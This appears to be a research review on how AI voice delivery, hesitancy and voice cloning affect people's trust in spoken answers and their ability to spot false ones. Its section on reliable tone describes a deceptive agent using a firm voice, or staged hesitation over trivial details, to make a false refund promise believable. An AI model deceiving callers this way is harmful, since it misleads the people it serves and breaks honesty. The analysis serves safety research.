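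In *τ-Voice* (2026), a test on real tasks, GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in text, while the best voice system completed 51% with clean audio and 38% with background noise, varied accents and natural turn-taking. These are different models, so speaking may account for only part of the difference.

GPT-Realtime-2's results also show how a slow answer can mislead people about a machine. With its reasoning set to high, the model took 2.33 seconds to produce audio and got 96.6% of the spoken reasoning questions right. At the minimal setting, it took 1.12 seconds and got 71.8%. A person who answers slowly is often unsure, but here the slower setting was much more accurate. Within either setting, slower answers could still be less accurate if harder questions take longer.

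### A test that nobody seems to have published

No published study appears to have tested whether the tone of a speech model's answers tracks their correctness or the model's internal confidence. Tao and colleagues list intonation, pitch and hesitation among the signs of confidence that current methods don't capture. Kuan and colleagues measured uncertainty but not tone. In studies of synthetic voices, researchers usually set the tone on purpose and test how people hear it.

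The evidence on words gives little reason to expect tone to track accuracy by itself. Speech models also copy hesitation from people, who hesitate for reasons other than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues point out that people hedge more when they talk to a boss or a teacher, and people may hesitate for the same reasons. In October 2026, the payments company Block presented Dessa, a speech model that it says it trained only on recorded human conversation. Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, reports that Dessa keeps the sighs, giggles and stumbles of those recordings. If some of those stumbles came from shy speakers, Dessa may stumble even when it is not unsure.

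Researchers could test whether a given system sounds surer when it is more likely to be right. They would have to keep the wording fixed, since otherwise listeners could pick up doubt from "I think", and long or unusual names would sound different from short ones. They could read out questions with four numbered options and have the system reply only with a sentence such as "The answer is number three". If they rotated the position of the correct option, the same sentence would be right for some questions and wrong for others, so they could compare recordings of identical words.

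The test questions should include some that only people find hard and some that only the model finds hard. If the voice hesitates over the first kind, it is probably imitating human doubt. Hesitation over the second kind may reflect the model's own uncertainty.

Two hundred questions would be too few to reliably detect an AUROC of 0.55, the level that human listeners reached with eyewitnesses. If 130 of the 200 answers were right, the AUROC could fall anywhere from 0.42 to 0.58 by chance, even if tone had nothing to do with accuracy. With 2,000 questions and the same share right, that range would narrow to between 0.47 and 0.53, which would be enough to detect an AUROC of 0.55. Speech models also vary their delivery at random, so researchers should record each answer several times and average the measurements.

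For each recording, software would measure the delay before the answer, speech rate, pauses, loudness and changes in pitch. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (2026) lists most of these as signs of doubt in people. It adds voice-quality measures such as jitter and shimmer, which are small irregularities in pitch and loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next. It warns against relying on counts of "um" and "uh", partly because automatic transcripts record them unreliably. *Evaluating Text-to-Speech Synthesis from a Large Discrete Token-based Speech Language Model* (2024) found that its speech recogniser missed some fillers in synthetic speech even after tuning. This would distort the experiment if the recogniser missed more fillers in wrong answers, though it may not matter when comparing two voices.

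Listeners would rate how sure the voice sounded from 0 to 100. They would hear the answers without the questions, so that a question's difficulty couldn't influence their ratings. Comparing the ratings with whether the answers were correct would give the ECE and AUROC of vocal confidence. *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech* (2011) is a useful precedent because it distinguished how certain people were from how certain they sounded. For an AI, the equivalent of the speaker's own certainty would be the probability it assigns to each option, measured while it is speaking because its accuracy can drop when it speaks.

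The comparison between designs would show where any signal came from.

| System | What a score reliably above 0.50 would suggest |
|---|---|
| Cascade without style tags | A flaw in the experiment, such as a delay that reveals how long the model reasoned |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Doubt reaches the voice through the hidden states |
| Qwen3-Omni | Doubt reaches the voice through the representation of the question's audio |
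| Moshi or a similar model | Doubt affects the sound because one network shapes both text and audio |
| A commercial voice service | Tone is useful to its callers, whatever the cause |

A program trained on the measurements might separate right from wrong answers when listeners can't. The voice would then contain information that people don't hear but a phone app could use. If listeners scored below 0.50, the tone would be misleading them. Researchers should also test accuracy and internal confidence in the same statistical model, as Goupil and Aucouturier did with people, since a voice could match the AI's confidence even when that confidence is misplaced.

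### Hesitation set by measured confidence

Developers could deliberately match a model's tone to its chance of being right. They could measure its confidence in each answer, adjust that measurement using the model's past accuracy, and choose a delivery that listeners hear as equally sure. An answer with a 60% chance of being right would then sound 60% sure. This would work even in a cascade, where a separate model turns text into speech, because a style tag could specify the delivery.

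Synthetic speech can already be made to sound more or less certain. The survey *Fillers in Spoken Language Understanding* (2023) describes a 2013 experiment in which combining delays with fillers made a system's spoken answers seem less certain to listeners. According to *From Delays to Densities* (2024), the vocal features that make people sound confident have the same effects in synthetic speech. But it notes that researchers usually ask how confident the speaker sounds, not how certain the information is. A caller might notice that an agent sounds hesitant without concluding that she should check the refund policy.

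Text models can learn to express confidence without special instructions, and the same training could work for speech. Tao and colleagues measured how much the meaning of a model's repeated answers varied, sorted its uncertainty into five levels, and trained it to answer in sentences that matched its level of uncertainty. For a small model, Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of its ordinary wording rose from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.73 on a set of general questions, and from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA. A speech developer could train on recordings at five levels of hesitancy instead of hedged sentences. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) uses rewards during training to teach text models the same thing.

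The voice could not separate right from wrong answers better than the measurement it is based on. The best measurement for the larger Qwen model has an AUROC of 0.85, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.47. If listeners' impressions added as much random variation as that measurement already has, d′ would fall by a factor of √2 to 1.04. The AUROC of vocal confidence would then be about 0.77, still far above the 0.55 that listeners achieved with eyewitnesses.

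Asking the model for ten answers before it speaks would leave a caller waiting, and conversation works best with delays under half a second. A probe avoids the wait because it uses activations that the model computes anyway.

Listeners also differ in how they interpret doubt. According to Ulmer and colleagues, people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, even in writing. Terranova and colleagues found that Japanese speakers rated strongly confident phrases lower than speakers of the six other languages did. A developer would have to test a hesitant delivery separately in each language, and could have the AI say the percentage aloud when the stakes are high.

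A system may do better to use its uncertainty to improve an answer before speaking. Kuan and colleagues had models reason at greater length only when they were uncertain. On one test, this raised the larger Qwen model's accuracy from 71% to 76% with 41% of the text that full reasoning would have needed. On another test, longer reasoning made the models worse, so the method didn't help. Sounding hesitant would be most useful for the doubts that remain after the system has done what it can to improve the answer.

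### A reliable tone in the service of a lie

The more reliably a firm voice goes with a right answer, the more useful that voice is to a deceptive model or to a company that instructs a model to deceive. Measuring confidence by how often a model's answers agree may not expose a lie. An agent instructed to close the sale might promise a refund in ten of ten attempts, even though the policy it was given rules out refunds. Because the answers all agree, the system would deliver the lie in its firmest voice.

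Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers. It sounds hesitant on 200 of them, including 100 honest mistakes. It sounds firm on the other 800, including 40 honest mistakes and ten lies. Callers who check only the hesitant answers find 100 mistakes and no lies. Checking 200 answers at random would find about 28 mistakes and two lies. Checking by tone is clearly better for finding mistakes, but it misses all the lies.

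An AI can also use hesitation to deceive. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that research on models' wording doesn't distinguish performed hesitancy from real expressions of uncertainty. An agent that stumbled over unimportant details, such as which gate has the shortest queue, could seem scrupulous and make its promise about refunds more believable.

Some voice systems can already sound as assured as a newsreader while making a false claim. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three systems to produce false claims. ChatGPT Voice did so in realistic, radio-style audio 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50% of the time, while Amazon's Alexa+ always refused. Because the systems were following a user's request, these results don't show that they deceive callers on their own initiative.

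A developer could answer the objection by checking for signs of lying instead of measuring consistency, either with a probe or by asking the question again without the sales instruction. The developer could then make the agent sound hesitant when the check suggests a lie. But a company that can tell its agent is about to lie has no good reason to let it lie in a hesitant voice when it could block the answer. A company that ordered the lie probably also chooses the voice, and can turn the hesitation off.

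## Whether people believe an AI more when they hear it than when they read it

An airline's AI agent can explain the refund policy in the same words by phone or by text chat. If callers believe the explanation more readily than readers do, the voice affects them even when its tone carries no information about whether the explanation is true. Most experiments on this measure how credible people find an answer, and fewer measure how well people tell true answers from false ones.

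### More belief without worse detection

Suppose people who read an agent's answers accept 80% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones, while people who hear them accept 90% and 83%. Sensitivity (d′) is almost the same for both groups:

reading: z(0.80) − z(0.70) = 0.84 − 0.52 = 0.32

listening: z(0.90) − z(0.83) = 1.28 − 0.95 = 0.33

The listeners tell true from false as well as the readers do, but they have a lower threshold for accepting an answer.

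| In 100 answers, 10 of them false | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| True answers accepted | 72 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| False answers accepted | 7 of 10 | 8.3 of 10 |
| Answers judged correctly | 75 | 82.7 |

Listeners accept more false answers than readers do but judge more answers correctly overall, because most of the answers are true. This advantage disappears if more than about 43% of the answers are false. In this example, listeners reject nine fewer true answers than readers and accept 1.3 more false ones, so they are worse off if accepting a false answer does more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a true one. That is plausible for the dose of a medicine but not for the starting time of a film.

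Similarly, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that among people using chatbots to look things up, those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's first answer was right and worse when it was wrong.

### The same answers, heard and read

In *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, Gaiser and Utz (2024) compared a smart speaker with a search engine in two experiments in Germany. Each participant either heard six answers in Alexa's voice or read the same six as search results. Half the answers contained false information, such as advice to feed a wolf if you meet one. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how authentic, believable and accurate each answer was.

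| Experiment | Average rating when read | Average rating when heard | Drop for false answers when read | Drop for false answers when heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (399 people) | 5.44 | 5.66 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Second (398 people) | 5.54 | 5.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Listeners rated the answers about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than readers did. Most of the difference came from the false answers, which listeners rated about 0.3 points higher in both experiments. For accurate answers, the difference was only about 0.1 points and could easily have been due to chance.

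Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, added a typed chatbot to the comparison. In two experiments, 1,222 participants watched a video of Alexa answering aloud, watched a recording of ChatGPT typing its answers, or read what looked like Wikipedia pages. The wording was the same in all three. Each inaccurate answer contained two to four errors, some of which people could catch without knowing the subject. For example, one answer recommended making loud noises near a wolf to avoid being noticed.

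In both experiments, participants' credibility ratings differed less between accurate and inaccurate answers when Alexa spoke them than when they appeared on a Wikipedia page. The effect was small, with the interaction between format and accuracy accounting for 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings in the first experiment and 2% in the second. Removing the brand names in the second experiment made no significant difference.

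Results for the typed chatbot, ChatGPT, were less consistent. In the first experiment, people separated accurate from inaccurate answers better with ChatGPT than with Alexa. In the second, they did not, and they did worse with ChatGPT than with Wikipedia. Some of the extra belief may come from the conversational format rather than from sound. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* supports this, since people found false health texts more credible as a conversation with a language model than as an online article.

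People's general opinions of a source did not predict how credible they found its information. Participants in the experiments by Anderl and colleagues said they trusted online encyclopedias more than voice assistants or chatbots, but rated the same information as more credible when Alexa spoke it. Asking customers whether they trust an airline's voice agent may therefore reveal little about whether they will believe what it says about refunds.

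### Whether listeners are worse at detection

A smaller gap between the ratings of true and false answers does not prove that people are worse at telling them apart. In the invented case, readers accepted 10 percentage points more of the true answers than of the false ones, compared with 7 points for listeners, yet d′ did not fall. The gap between ratings can shrink in the same way near the top of a scale, and the average ratings in Gaiser and Utz's experiments were already above 5.4 out of 7.

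Calculating an AUROC from the ratings could help show whether people are worse at detecting errors in speech or just rate spoken answers more generously. If they were only more generous, the order of the answers would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Gaiser and Utz have published their data, so other researchers could calculate it. Until someone does, the evidence suggests that people detect errors less well in speech, but it can't rule out a general rise in belief.

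The two sets of experiments are also not fully independent. Utz worked on both, both used Alexa's voice, and they shared some topics, including wolves and the number of bones in the human body. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), from the same institute, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, reports that in March Gaiser defended a doctoral thesis on the credibility of smart speakers.

Both teams tested errors that researchers had planted in finished text, not answers that an AI system itself represented as false. This may not matter much for a cascade, which reads the same words aloud in the same way whether they are a lie or an honest mistake. But a model that generates its own speech could give different results if its tone changed when it lied.

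Bond and DePaulo found no reliable difference between recordings and transcripts in how accurately people judge other people's lies. Human voices may contain weak clues that partly make up for what listeners lose by not having the text. In the Alexa experiments, the voice contained no such clues.

### Adding a voice to text on the screen

In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) kept the text of each answer on the screen for everyone, so that people who heard it could still read it. They had 2,165 adults in the United States ask what looked like a language model 20 prepared questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking. Half only read the answers, while the others also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud.

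Participants who heard the answers rated them as slightly more accurate than participants who read them. The coefficient was 0.1 in a model that compared each format with the average of the two, so the formats differed by about 0.2 on a log-odds scale. If a typical reader called an answer "mostly accurate" or better half the time, a typical listener would do so about 55% of the time. The effect was about half as large for questions about medications.

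The published standard error may understate the uncertainty in this effect. Cohn and colleagues report a standard error of 0.004, but they report 0.03 and 0.04 for the voice's effect on two other ratings by the same people. With a standard error that large, the effect would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

The voice did not change how trustworthy participants found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they intended to check the answer elsewhere. It did make the system seem a little more human. The experiment found a small increase in belief, but it did not compare true answers with false ones, so it can't show whether the voice made deception easier or harder to detect. The increase can't have come from participants being unable to reread the answer, because the text was available the whole time.

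### What people do after listening

In *Voicing Uncertainty*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) tested whether speech changes decisions as well as ratings. They gave 218 people in the United States a budget of $12,000 and 12 forecasts of the night's lowest temperature. For each night, participants chose whether to spend $1,000 on salting the roads. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $3,000. Salting was therefore worthwhile when the chance of frost was at least

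1,000 ÷ 3,000 = one third

Some participants saw a graph of the likely temperatures. Others saw the same graph without its temperature scale and either read a description or heard it in one of six synthetic voices, three male and three female. The description gave the most likely temperature, the range that had a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature, and the full range.

Listeners made more risky decisions than expected, leaving roads unsalted when frost was likely, and more over-cautious ones, salting when it was unlikely. This suggests that they used the information less well, much as a lower d′ produces more errors of both kinds. If speech had only made them bolder, they should have made fewer over-cautious decisions. The temperature at which people typically switched to salting did not differ significantly between formats.

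Listeners were nevertheless more confident in their decisions than readers, at 85.5 against 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100. They rated their trust in the forecast at 6.7 out of 10 and readers at 6.3, but the difference was not significant. In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers found higher trust in speech when there was no graph. Measuring only trust would have missed the effect on decisions in the newer experiment.

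The forecasts were honest, so people who misused them were not deceived. The comparison with text also rests on few people, because only one of the eight groups read the description, or about 27 people if the groups were equal in size. But the speech program slowed down for the numbers and for phrases such as "could potentially", so the listeners' extra mistakes can't be explained by the voice rushing through important details.

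Speech can also influence choices that have no right answer. Mariadassou (2019) had 778 people choose between two word games, one of which came with a recommendation. Participants followed spoken recommendations more often than handwritten ones (coefficient 0.382). If that coefficient is the difference in log-odds between the two formats, the odds of following the recommendation were about 1.5 times as high for speech. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a series of studies by Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav with similar results for brownies, blenders and beer, including some with computer-generated voices. These results don't show that listeners are easier to deceive, because people can follow a recommendation without believing anything false.

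### When a voice makes people more cautious

Speech does not always make people more compliant than text. In *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025) asked 343 people in the United Kingdom to imagine using a voice app for taxis, fitness or recipes. Participants read or heard a request for personal data and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to accept it. The spoken requests used a synthetic female voice with a British accent.

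The requests had three levels of intrusiveness. At the medium level, for example, the taxi app asked for the user's pick-up address and phone number, which it would also use to send special offers, share with other companies in Europe and keep for six months. Listeners were significantly less willing than readers to accept requests at this level. Assuming the two groups were about equal in size, a randomly chosen listener would be more willing than a randomly chosen reader in about 36% of pairs. The differences at the low and high levels were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

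Leschanowsky and colleagues suggest that spoken requests for data may be unfamiliar or give people less sense of control. Some participants said they would prefer written text or a link to more information. A request for data also differs from an answer to a question because people can believe the request and still refuse it. An airline's voice agent might therefore be more convincing than written text about refunds but less successful at getting permission to sell a caller's phone number.

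In a second study, the team tested whether a company could use speech rate to push people towards a choice. They played 594 people a spoken request from the fitness app, followed by "Please choose Decline or Accept". In some versions, one option was spoken 20% faster. The researchers expected the faster word to stand out less, so that people would choose the other one.

| Request | Accepted at normal speed | Accepted with faster "Decline" | Accepted with faster "Accept" |
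|---|---|---|---|
| Low intrusiveness | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Medium intrusiveness | 39.7% | 44.3% | 55.8% |
| High intrusiveness | 25.0% | 31.8% | 23.3% |

None of the differences within a row was significant. Speeding up "Accept" should have reduced acceptance, but at the medium level acceptance was 16 points higher than at normal speed. When the researchers combined the two altered versions, the odds of accepting were about 1.5 times as high as in the normal version (p = 0.047). They had not predicted this, and a p-value so close to the usual cut-off of 0.05 after several other tests is weak evidence. Participants who heard an altered version neither rated the speed of the words as more important to their choice nor regretted the choice more, so if the effect is real, people are unlikely to notice it or learn from it.

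### OpenAI's tests of persuasion by voice

In 2024, outside testers of GPT-4o warned OpenAI that spoken falsehoods might also be especially persuasive, particularly when a user told the model to speak with emotion or emphasis. Based on its own tests, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and just inside the medium range for text.

For its voice tests, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race. Participants listened to an audio clip or had a conversation, and OpenAI measured how much their party preferences changed. GPT-4o's clips changed opinions 78% as much as clips made by people, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with a person. Little or no effect remained a week later, when OpenAI estimated it at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips.

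For text, OpenAI compared GPT-4o articles and chatbots on political topics to articles by professional writers. The AI was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall.

The ratings suggest that text was more persuasive than voice, but the text and voice tests can't establish this because they measured different outcomes and compared the AI with different human alternatives. To isolate the effect of the voice, OpenAI would have had to present the same arguments in speech and in writing. The tests, which are now mainly of historical interest, also measured changes of opinion whether or not the arguments were accurate.

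### What listeners lose when they can't see the text

Speech may be harder to check than text because listeners can't look back at earlier words, don't control the pace, and have no links to follow. Utz argues that people find inconsistencies more easily in writing because they can reread it. Suppose an agent promises a full refund until Friday and, a minute later, mentions that cancellations need seven days' notice. A reader can compare the two statements directly, while a caller has to remember the first one.

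The results for typed chatbots suggest that rereading is only part of the explanation. In the second experiment by Anderl and colleagues, people were no better at judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's typed answers than of Alexa's spoken ones, even though they could reread the typed answers. Listeners in both experiments reported as much mental effort as readers, so they showed no sign of paying less attention. They found the information slightly harder to process, rating its ease at 5.6 out of 7 in the first experiment, compared with 6.0 for Wikipedia.

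People can replay recordings, but they seldom do. In the road-salting experiment, participants played the forecast only once in 69% of trials and twice in 22%. Each replay took about 30 seconds, whereas a reader can glance back at a number in a moment. Only 12 participants wrote the numbers down. On a live call, asking the agent to repeat itself may not help, because a language model can word its answer differently the second time.

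None of these experiments tested the effect of pace separately. Leschanowsky and colleagues changed the speed of single words. People who heard road-salting forecasts took 51 seconds over each decision, compared with 36 for people who read them. But they spent about 30 of those 51 seconds listening, and could not skip the easy parts to spend more time on the difficult ones.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing some participants text that appears one phrase at a time, at the speed of speech, and then disappears. If those readers missed as many errors as listeners, the cause would be losing control over the text, not hearing a voice. Another group could hear the answer while seeing a full transcript. All participants should judge each answer true or false so that researchers can calculate d′ for each format.

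Gaiser and Utz partly tested the effect of links. They varied whether an answer named a reputable source, a less reputable one or none, but participants had no links to open. In both experiments, listeners rated answers with no source about as credible as answers that named a reputable one (5.79 against 5.80 in the first, and 5.91 against 5.81 in the second). Readers rated answers without a source lower in the first experiment (5.37 against 5.65), but not in the second. So it is uncertain whether a missing source matters less in speech than in text.

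There is also little evidence that hearing an answer makes people less likely to look it up. In the first experiment by Anderl and colleagues, 44 of the 600 people recruited admitted to checking facts online, and the share did not differ significantly between formats. Cohn and colleagues found no difference in people's intention to check. But people taking an online survey are already at a screen, whereas someone who asks a smart speaker a question while cooking would have to stop and find one.

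Speech can make deception by omission easier to notice. *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information* tested how people choosing a restaurant reacted when they were not given its grade, such as an A or a C. They were more likely to mention the grade when explaining their decision if a conversation had left it out than if a Yelp-style listing had, and more likely still if they heard a pause in the conversation. A caller who asks about cancellation fees and hears the agent hesitate and change the subject may therefore notice the omission, while someone reading a long policy page might not realise the fees are missing.

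## How confident, hesitant and humanlike synthetic voices affect trust

An airline that has decided what its voice agent tells callers about refunds must still choose how the agent sounds. Researchers study the effect of that choice by changing the voice while keeping the words the same, or nearly the same. Some ask listeners how confident or competent the speaker seems. Others record which product people pick or how much money they hand over, which is closer to what matters when an agent makes a false promise.

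### What makes a synthetic voice sound sure

Kirkland, Lameris and colleagues (2022), in *Where’s the uh, hesitation?*, trained a speech program on 25 unscripted monologues by an Irish man, so it learned his way of saying "uh". The program spoke eight sentences, including "I think that's the more accurate version", in three versions each, with an "uh" at the beginning, in the middle or not at all. Average pitch and speed each had three settings, which made 216 recordings. Thirty-four people rated every recording on a slider from "very hesitant" to "very confident".

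The voice sounded most confident without an "uh" and most hesitant with one in the middle of the sentence. Lower pitch and faster speech also made it sound more confident, but the "uh" mattered more than either. The effects were roughly additive, so the voice that sounded most confident was low, fast and free of fillers like "uh". Kirkland and colleagues suggest that developers could use fillers to make large changes in how uncertain a system sounds, and pitch and speed to make smaller ones.

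Kirkland and colleagues set only the average pitch and let the program determine how pitch moved within each sentence. They point out that the program may have raised the average partly by ending some sentences on a rise, and listeners may have reacted to those rises. This could explain why their result for pitch seems to conflict with the experiments by Goupil and colleagues on made-up French words, in which a falling pitch conveyed certainty and average pitch did not.

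The effects could be smaller in a real call. Each listener heard 27 versions of every sentence, which makes an added "uh" hard to miss, whereas a caller may hear a refund policy only once. All the sentences began with "I think", so the words already expressed some doubt. Listeners also rated only how confident the speaker sounded, not whether they believed him.

### Why a hesitant agent can seem more competent

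Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, found that people did not think less of a speech agent that said "uh" or "um", though these hesitations might make a speaker sound unsure. People in Ireland played an online game with a simulated agent. The participant and the agent took turns describing a picture on a grid for the other to select, and each could see some squares that the other could not. The agent began its descriptions with "uh" or "um" for some participants and spoke fluently for the rest. Its speech was pre-recorded, and participants never learned whether they had selected the right pictures.

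Participants rated the agent's competence and dependability in a questionnaire before and after the game. The paper reports 61 participants, but the analysis covers 56, 30 with the fluent agent and 26 with the hesitant one. Ratings of the fluent agent fell significantly during the game, while those of the hesitant agent stayed the same. This difference in how the ratings changed accounted for about 6% of the otherwise unexplained variation. Hesitation had no significant effect on how humanlike or flexible the agent seemed.

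Jacka and colleagues summarize this as people finding the hesitant agent more competent. Participants completed the first questionnaire before hearing their partner, so it recorded what they expected of speech agents in general. The hesitant agent met those expectations and the fluent one fell short, so hesitation prevented a drop in perceived competence rather than raising it. Jacka and colleagues suggest that hesitation suited a game in which neither player could see everything. A partner that answers instantly there may seem not to have understood the problem.

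A voice can therefore sound less sure and still make the speaker seem more capable, as when a doctor pauses before answering an unusual question. But the doctor's pause may reflect real thought, whereas the agent's "um" in the game was part of a recording. Jacka and colleagues put that filler at the start of the description, where Kirkland and colleagues had found that it reduced confidence less than in the middle, which may help explain why hesitation did no harm in the game.

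### Voices that change what people choose

Dubiel, Sergeeva and Leiva (2024), in *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, tested whether a more humanlike voice affects decisions. In the first stage, 50 people in the United States rated three male voices reading meal suggestions. One was Joey, an older Amazon voice that joins pieces of recorded speech. The other two came from a neural network that closely imitates human speakers. Listeners found both neural voices easier to understand, more enjoyable and better suited to the task than Joey.

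In the second stage, 101 other people chose the more appealing meal in each of four pairs. For 73 of them, Joey presented one meal in each pair and a neural voice presented the other. The remaining 28, a control group, heard Joey present both. Dubiel and colleagues report that people tended to choose the meal the neural voice presented, with a small-to-medium effect (Cramér's V = 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1).

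The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.033 suggests. The test used 146 observations, twice the number of people who heard both kinds of voice. It apparently counted each person twice, once by how often they chose the neural voice and once by how often they rejected it. These two numbers always add up to four, so the second adds no information. Counting each person once would halve the test statistic from 10.5 to about 5.3 and its degrees of freedom from four to two, giving a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

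It is also unclear what people liked about the neural voices. Joey spoke at 100 words a minute and the others at 150 and 180. Joey also had a lower and flatter pitch. People may have preferred a livelier delivery, or found a meal easier to remember when it was described at a normal speed.

When Dubiel and colleagues asked what had influenced their choices, participants ranked presentation lowest on average among seven factors, though not significantly below three of the others. Those who had heard a neural voice rated presentation as more important than the control group did, so they may have been partly aware of its influence. Nobody lied to participants about the food, so the experiment bears on deception only because a pleasant voice could attract people to a false offer in the same way.

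In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing deception. They created authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent and uncertain versions of female voices in Mandarin, each at a normal and an exaggerated strength. In a pilot, 24 people chose the correct style from six options, including neutral, 72% of the time. They correctly told normal from exaggerated versions only 56% of the time.

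Another 36 people, with an average age of 22.6, took part in the main study. They shopped on a mock website and chose between pieces of information to answer questions. Zhang and colleagues used the altered voice for the option they wanted people to choose, which was false in the question-answering task.

| Option and voice | Chosen with a neutral voice | Chosen with the altered voice | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
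|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, exaggerated authoritative voice | 2.9% | 61.7% | 58.8 | 2,028% |
| False answer, authoritative voice | 22.7% | 77.3% | 54.6 | 241% |
| False answer, emotional voice | 27.2% | 81.8% | 54.6 | 201% |
| False answer, friendly voice | 34.8% | 55.9% | 21.1 | 61% |

The abstract's figure of up to +2027.6% is the relative rise in the first row. It is so large mainly because hardly anyone chose the product when it had a neutral voice. The authoritative voice increased false answers by nearly the same number of percentage points, but the relative rise was only about an eighth as large.

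The small sample also makes the headline figure unstable. The percentages for the product are consistent with 1 of 34 people choosing it with the neutral voice and 21 of 34 with the exaggerated one. If one more person had chosen it with the neutral voice, the relative rise would have been 950%. The true share choosing it with the neutral voice could plausibly be as high as 15%, which would make the rise about 300%. That would still be a large effect, but the result is not a good reason to expect an authoritative voice to multiply an airline's sales by 21.

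Zhang and colleagues also adjusted some of the texts to suit the voices, so the words were not identical. The friendly voice at normal strength was meant to have a higher average pitch than the authoritative one, but its pitch was lower (225 hertz versus 238 hertz). The study therefore shows that these particular recordings affected choices, but not which feature of the voice was responsible.

The second row of the table matters most for deception because it shows people choosing a false answer more than three times as often when an authoritative voice presented it. But there is no comparison with the same voice presenting the true answer, which people might have been just as likely to follow. In that case, the voice would have made people more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was correct, without necessarily making them worse at telling true from false.

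### Whether experience corrects a first impression

Someone who follows a persuasive voice and regrets it might trust it less next time. *Trust in artificial voices* (Torre, Goslin and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on this, using a repeated investment game. The player sends some money to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to return. The amount sent in each round measures the player's trust.

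Torre and colleagues describe a "congruency effect", in which trust depends on whether a partner's behaviour matches the first impression. *The influence of perceived vocal traits on trusting behaviours* (Knight, Lavan and colleagues, 2021) reports that people invested especially little when a partner with a trustworthy-sounding voice turned out to be mean. A pleasant voice can thus become a disadvantage once people see the speaker behave badly. *The impact of voice on trust attributions* (2017), a University of Plymouth thesis on the same effect, concludes that first impressions of a voice may not predict how much people will trust the speaker later.

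Knight and colleagues point out that the partners in these games made relevant claims, such as promising to return more money, and that several experiments used regional accents with strong stereotypes. Listeners may have reacted to what the speakers promised or where they seemed to come from. Knight and colleagues therefore recorded one man with a standard southern English accent saying short phrases such as "Hello, it's me", once cheerfully and once neutrally. In a pilot, people rated the cheerful version 5.3 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the neutral version 4.2.

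Eighty people then played 20 rounds with a supposed partner who had one of these voices. They received 10 units each round and could invest 1 to 10 of them. A generous partner returned an average of 180% of the investment, and a mean partner returned 60%. People invested about 7.6 units in the generous partner with either voice. They invested 4.0 units in the mean partner when the voice was cheerful and 4.5 when it was neutral, but this difference was not significant. A statistical comparison strongly favored the voice having no effect overall.

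The voice might still have mattered before people saw how the partner behaved. In the first round, they invested 6.2 units in the cheerful partner and 5.7 in the neutral one. This difference was not significant either, but the evidence was too weak to rule out a small effect.

Players in these games got quick, unmistakable feedback because they heard a voice, invested, and saw the return before the next round. A caller who believes a false promise about refunds may not find out it was false until she cancels her flight weeks later, if she cancels at all, and then she may blame a change of policy.

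Learning to ignore tone is also harder than learning to distrust a partner. The caller would have to check many firm and hesitant answers to notice that the firm ones are no more reliable. If she checked 50 of each and found 40 right in both groups, she still could not rule out that firm answers are about 15 percentage points more reliable, and few people will ever check that many answers from an airline.

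### A bot with the listener's own voice

A system can also make its voice resemble the listener's. In Schanke, Burtch and Ray's *Digital Lyrebirds*, participants phoned a number and read out a consent statement, from which software could copy their voices. They then played a trust game in which their partner tried to persuade them to hand over $1.25. According to Zamir (2024), in a review for Jotwell, the partner could keep everything or roll a die that gave the participant a five-in-six chance of receiving $3.50. Handing over the money was worthwhile, on average, if the chance that the partner would roll was at least

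1.25 ÷ (5/6 × 3.50) ≈ 43%

Half the participants heard the message in a copy of their own voice and half in another voice. Independently of this, half were told their partner was an AI system, while the others believed it was another player. People were significantly more likely to hand over the money when they heard their own voice, and telling them the partner was an AI system made no detectable difference to this effect. The effect was stronger when the copy was clearer, and it came partly from people feeling similar to their partner.

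Zamir notes that participants learned they were dealing with a bot but not that it was copying them. A warning about the copied voice might have worked better. The experiment therefore shows only that this kind of disclosure did not help.

*Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust* (Schanke, Burtch and Ray, 2022) reports an earlier version of the experiment, with 1,118 participants in seven groups. Among those who heard a copy of their own voice and knew they were playing with a machine, 89.5% trusted it, compared with 75.4% of all participants. Participants trusted the copied voice more than a default voice, but no more than a written message. Adding the default voice to a promise may have made it less convincing, and copying the listener's voice may only have made up for that.

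In that earlier version, the agent always rolled the die, so trusting it was a good decision, and the copied voice led more people to make it. But the same voice would presumably have been just as persuasive if the agent had planned to keep the money. Schanke and colleagues describe their copies as rough because they came from telephone recordings. Copies have improved since, and in July 2026 Nautilus interviewed a researcher who co-wrote a newer study about why people are easily persuaded by voices like their own, for *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones*.

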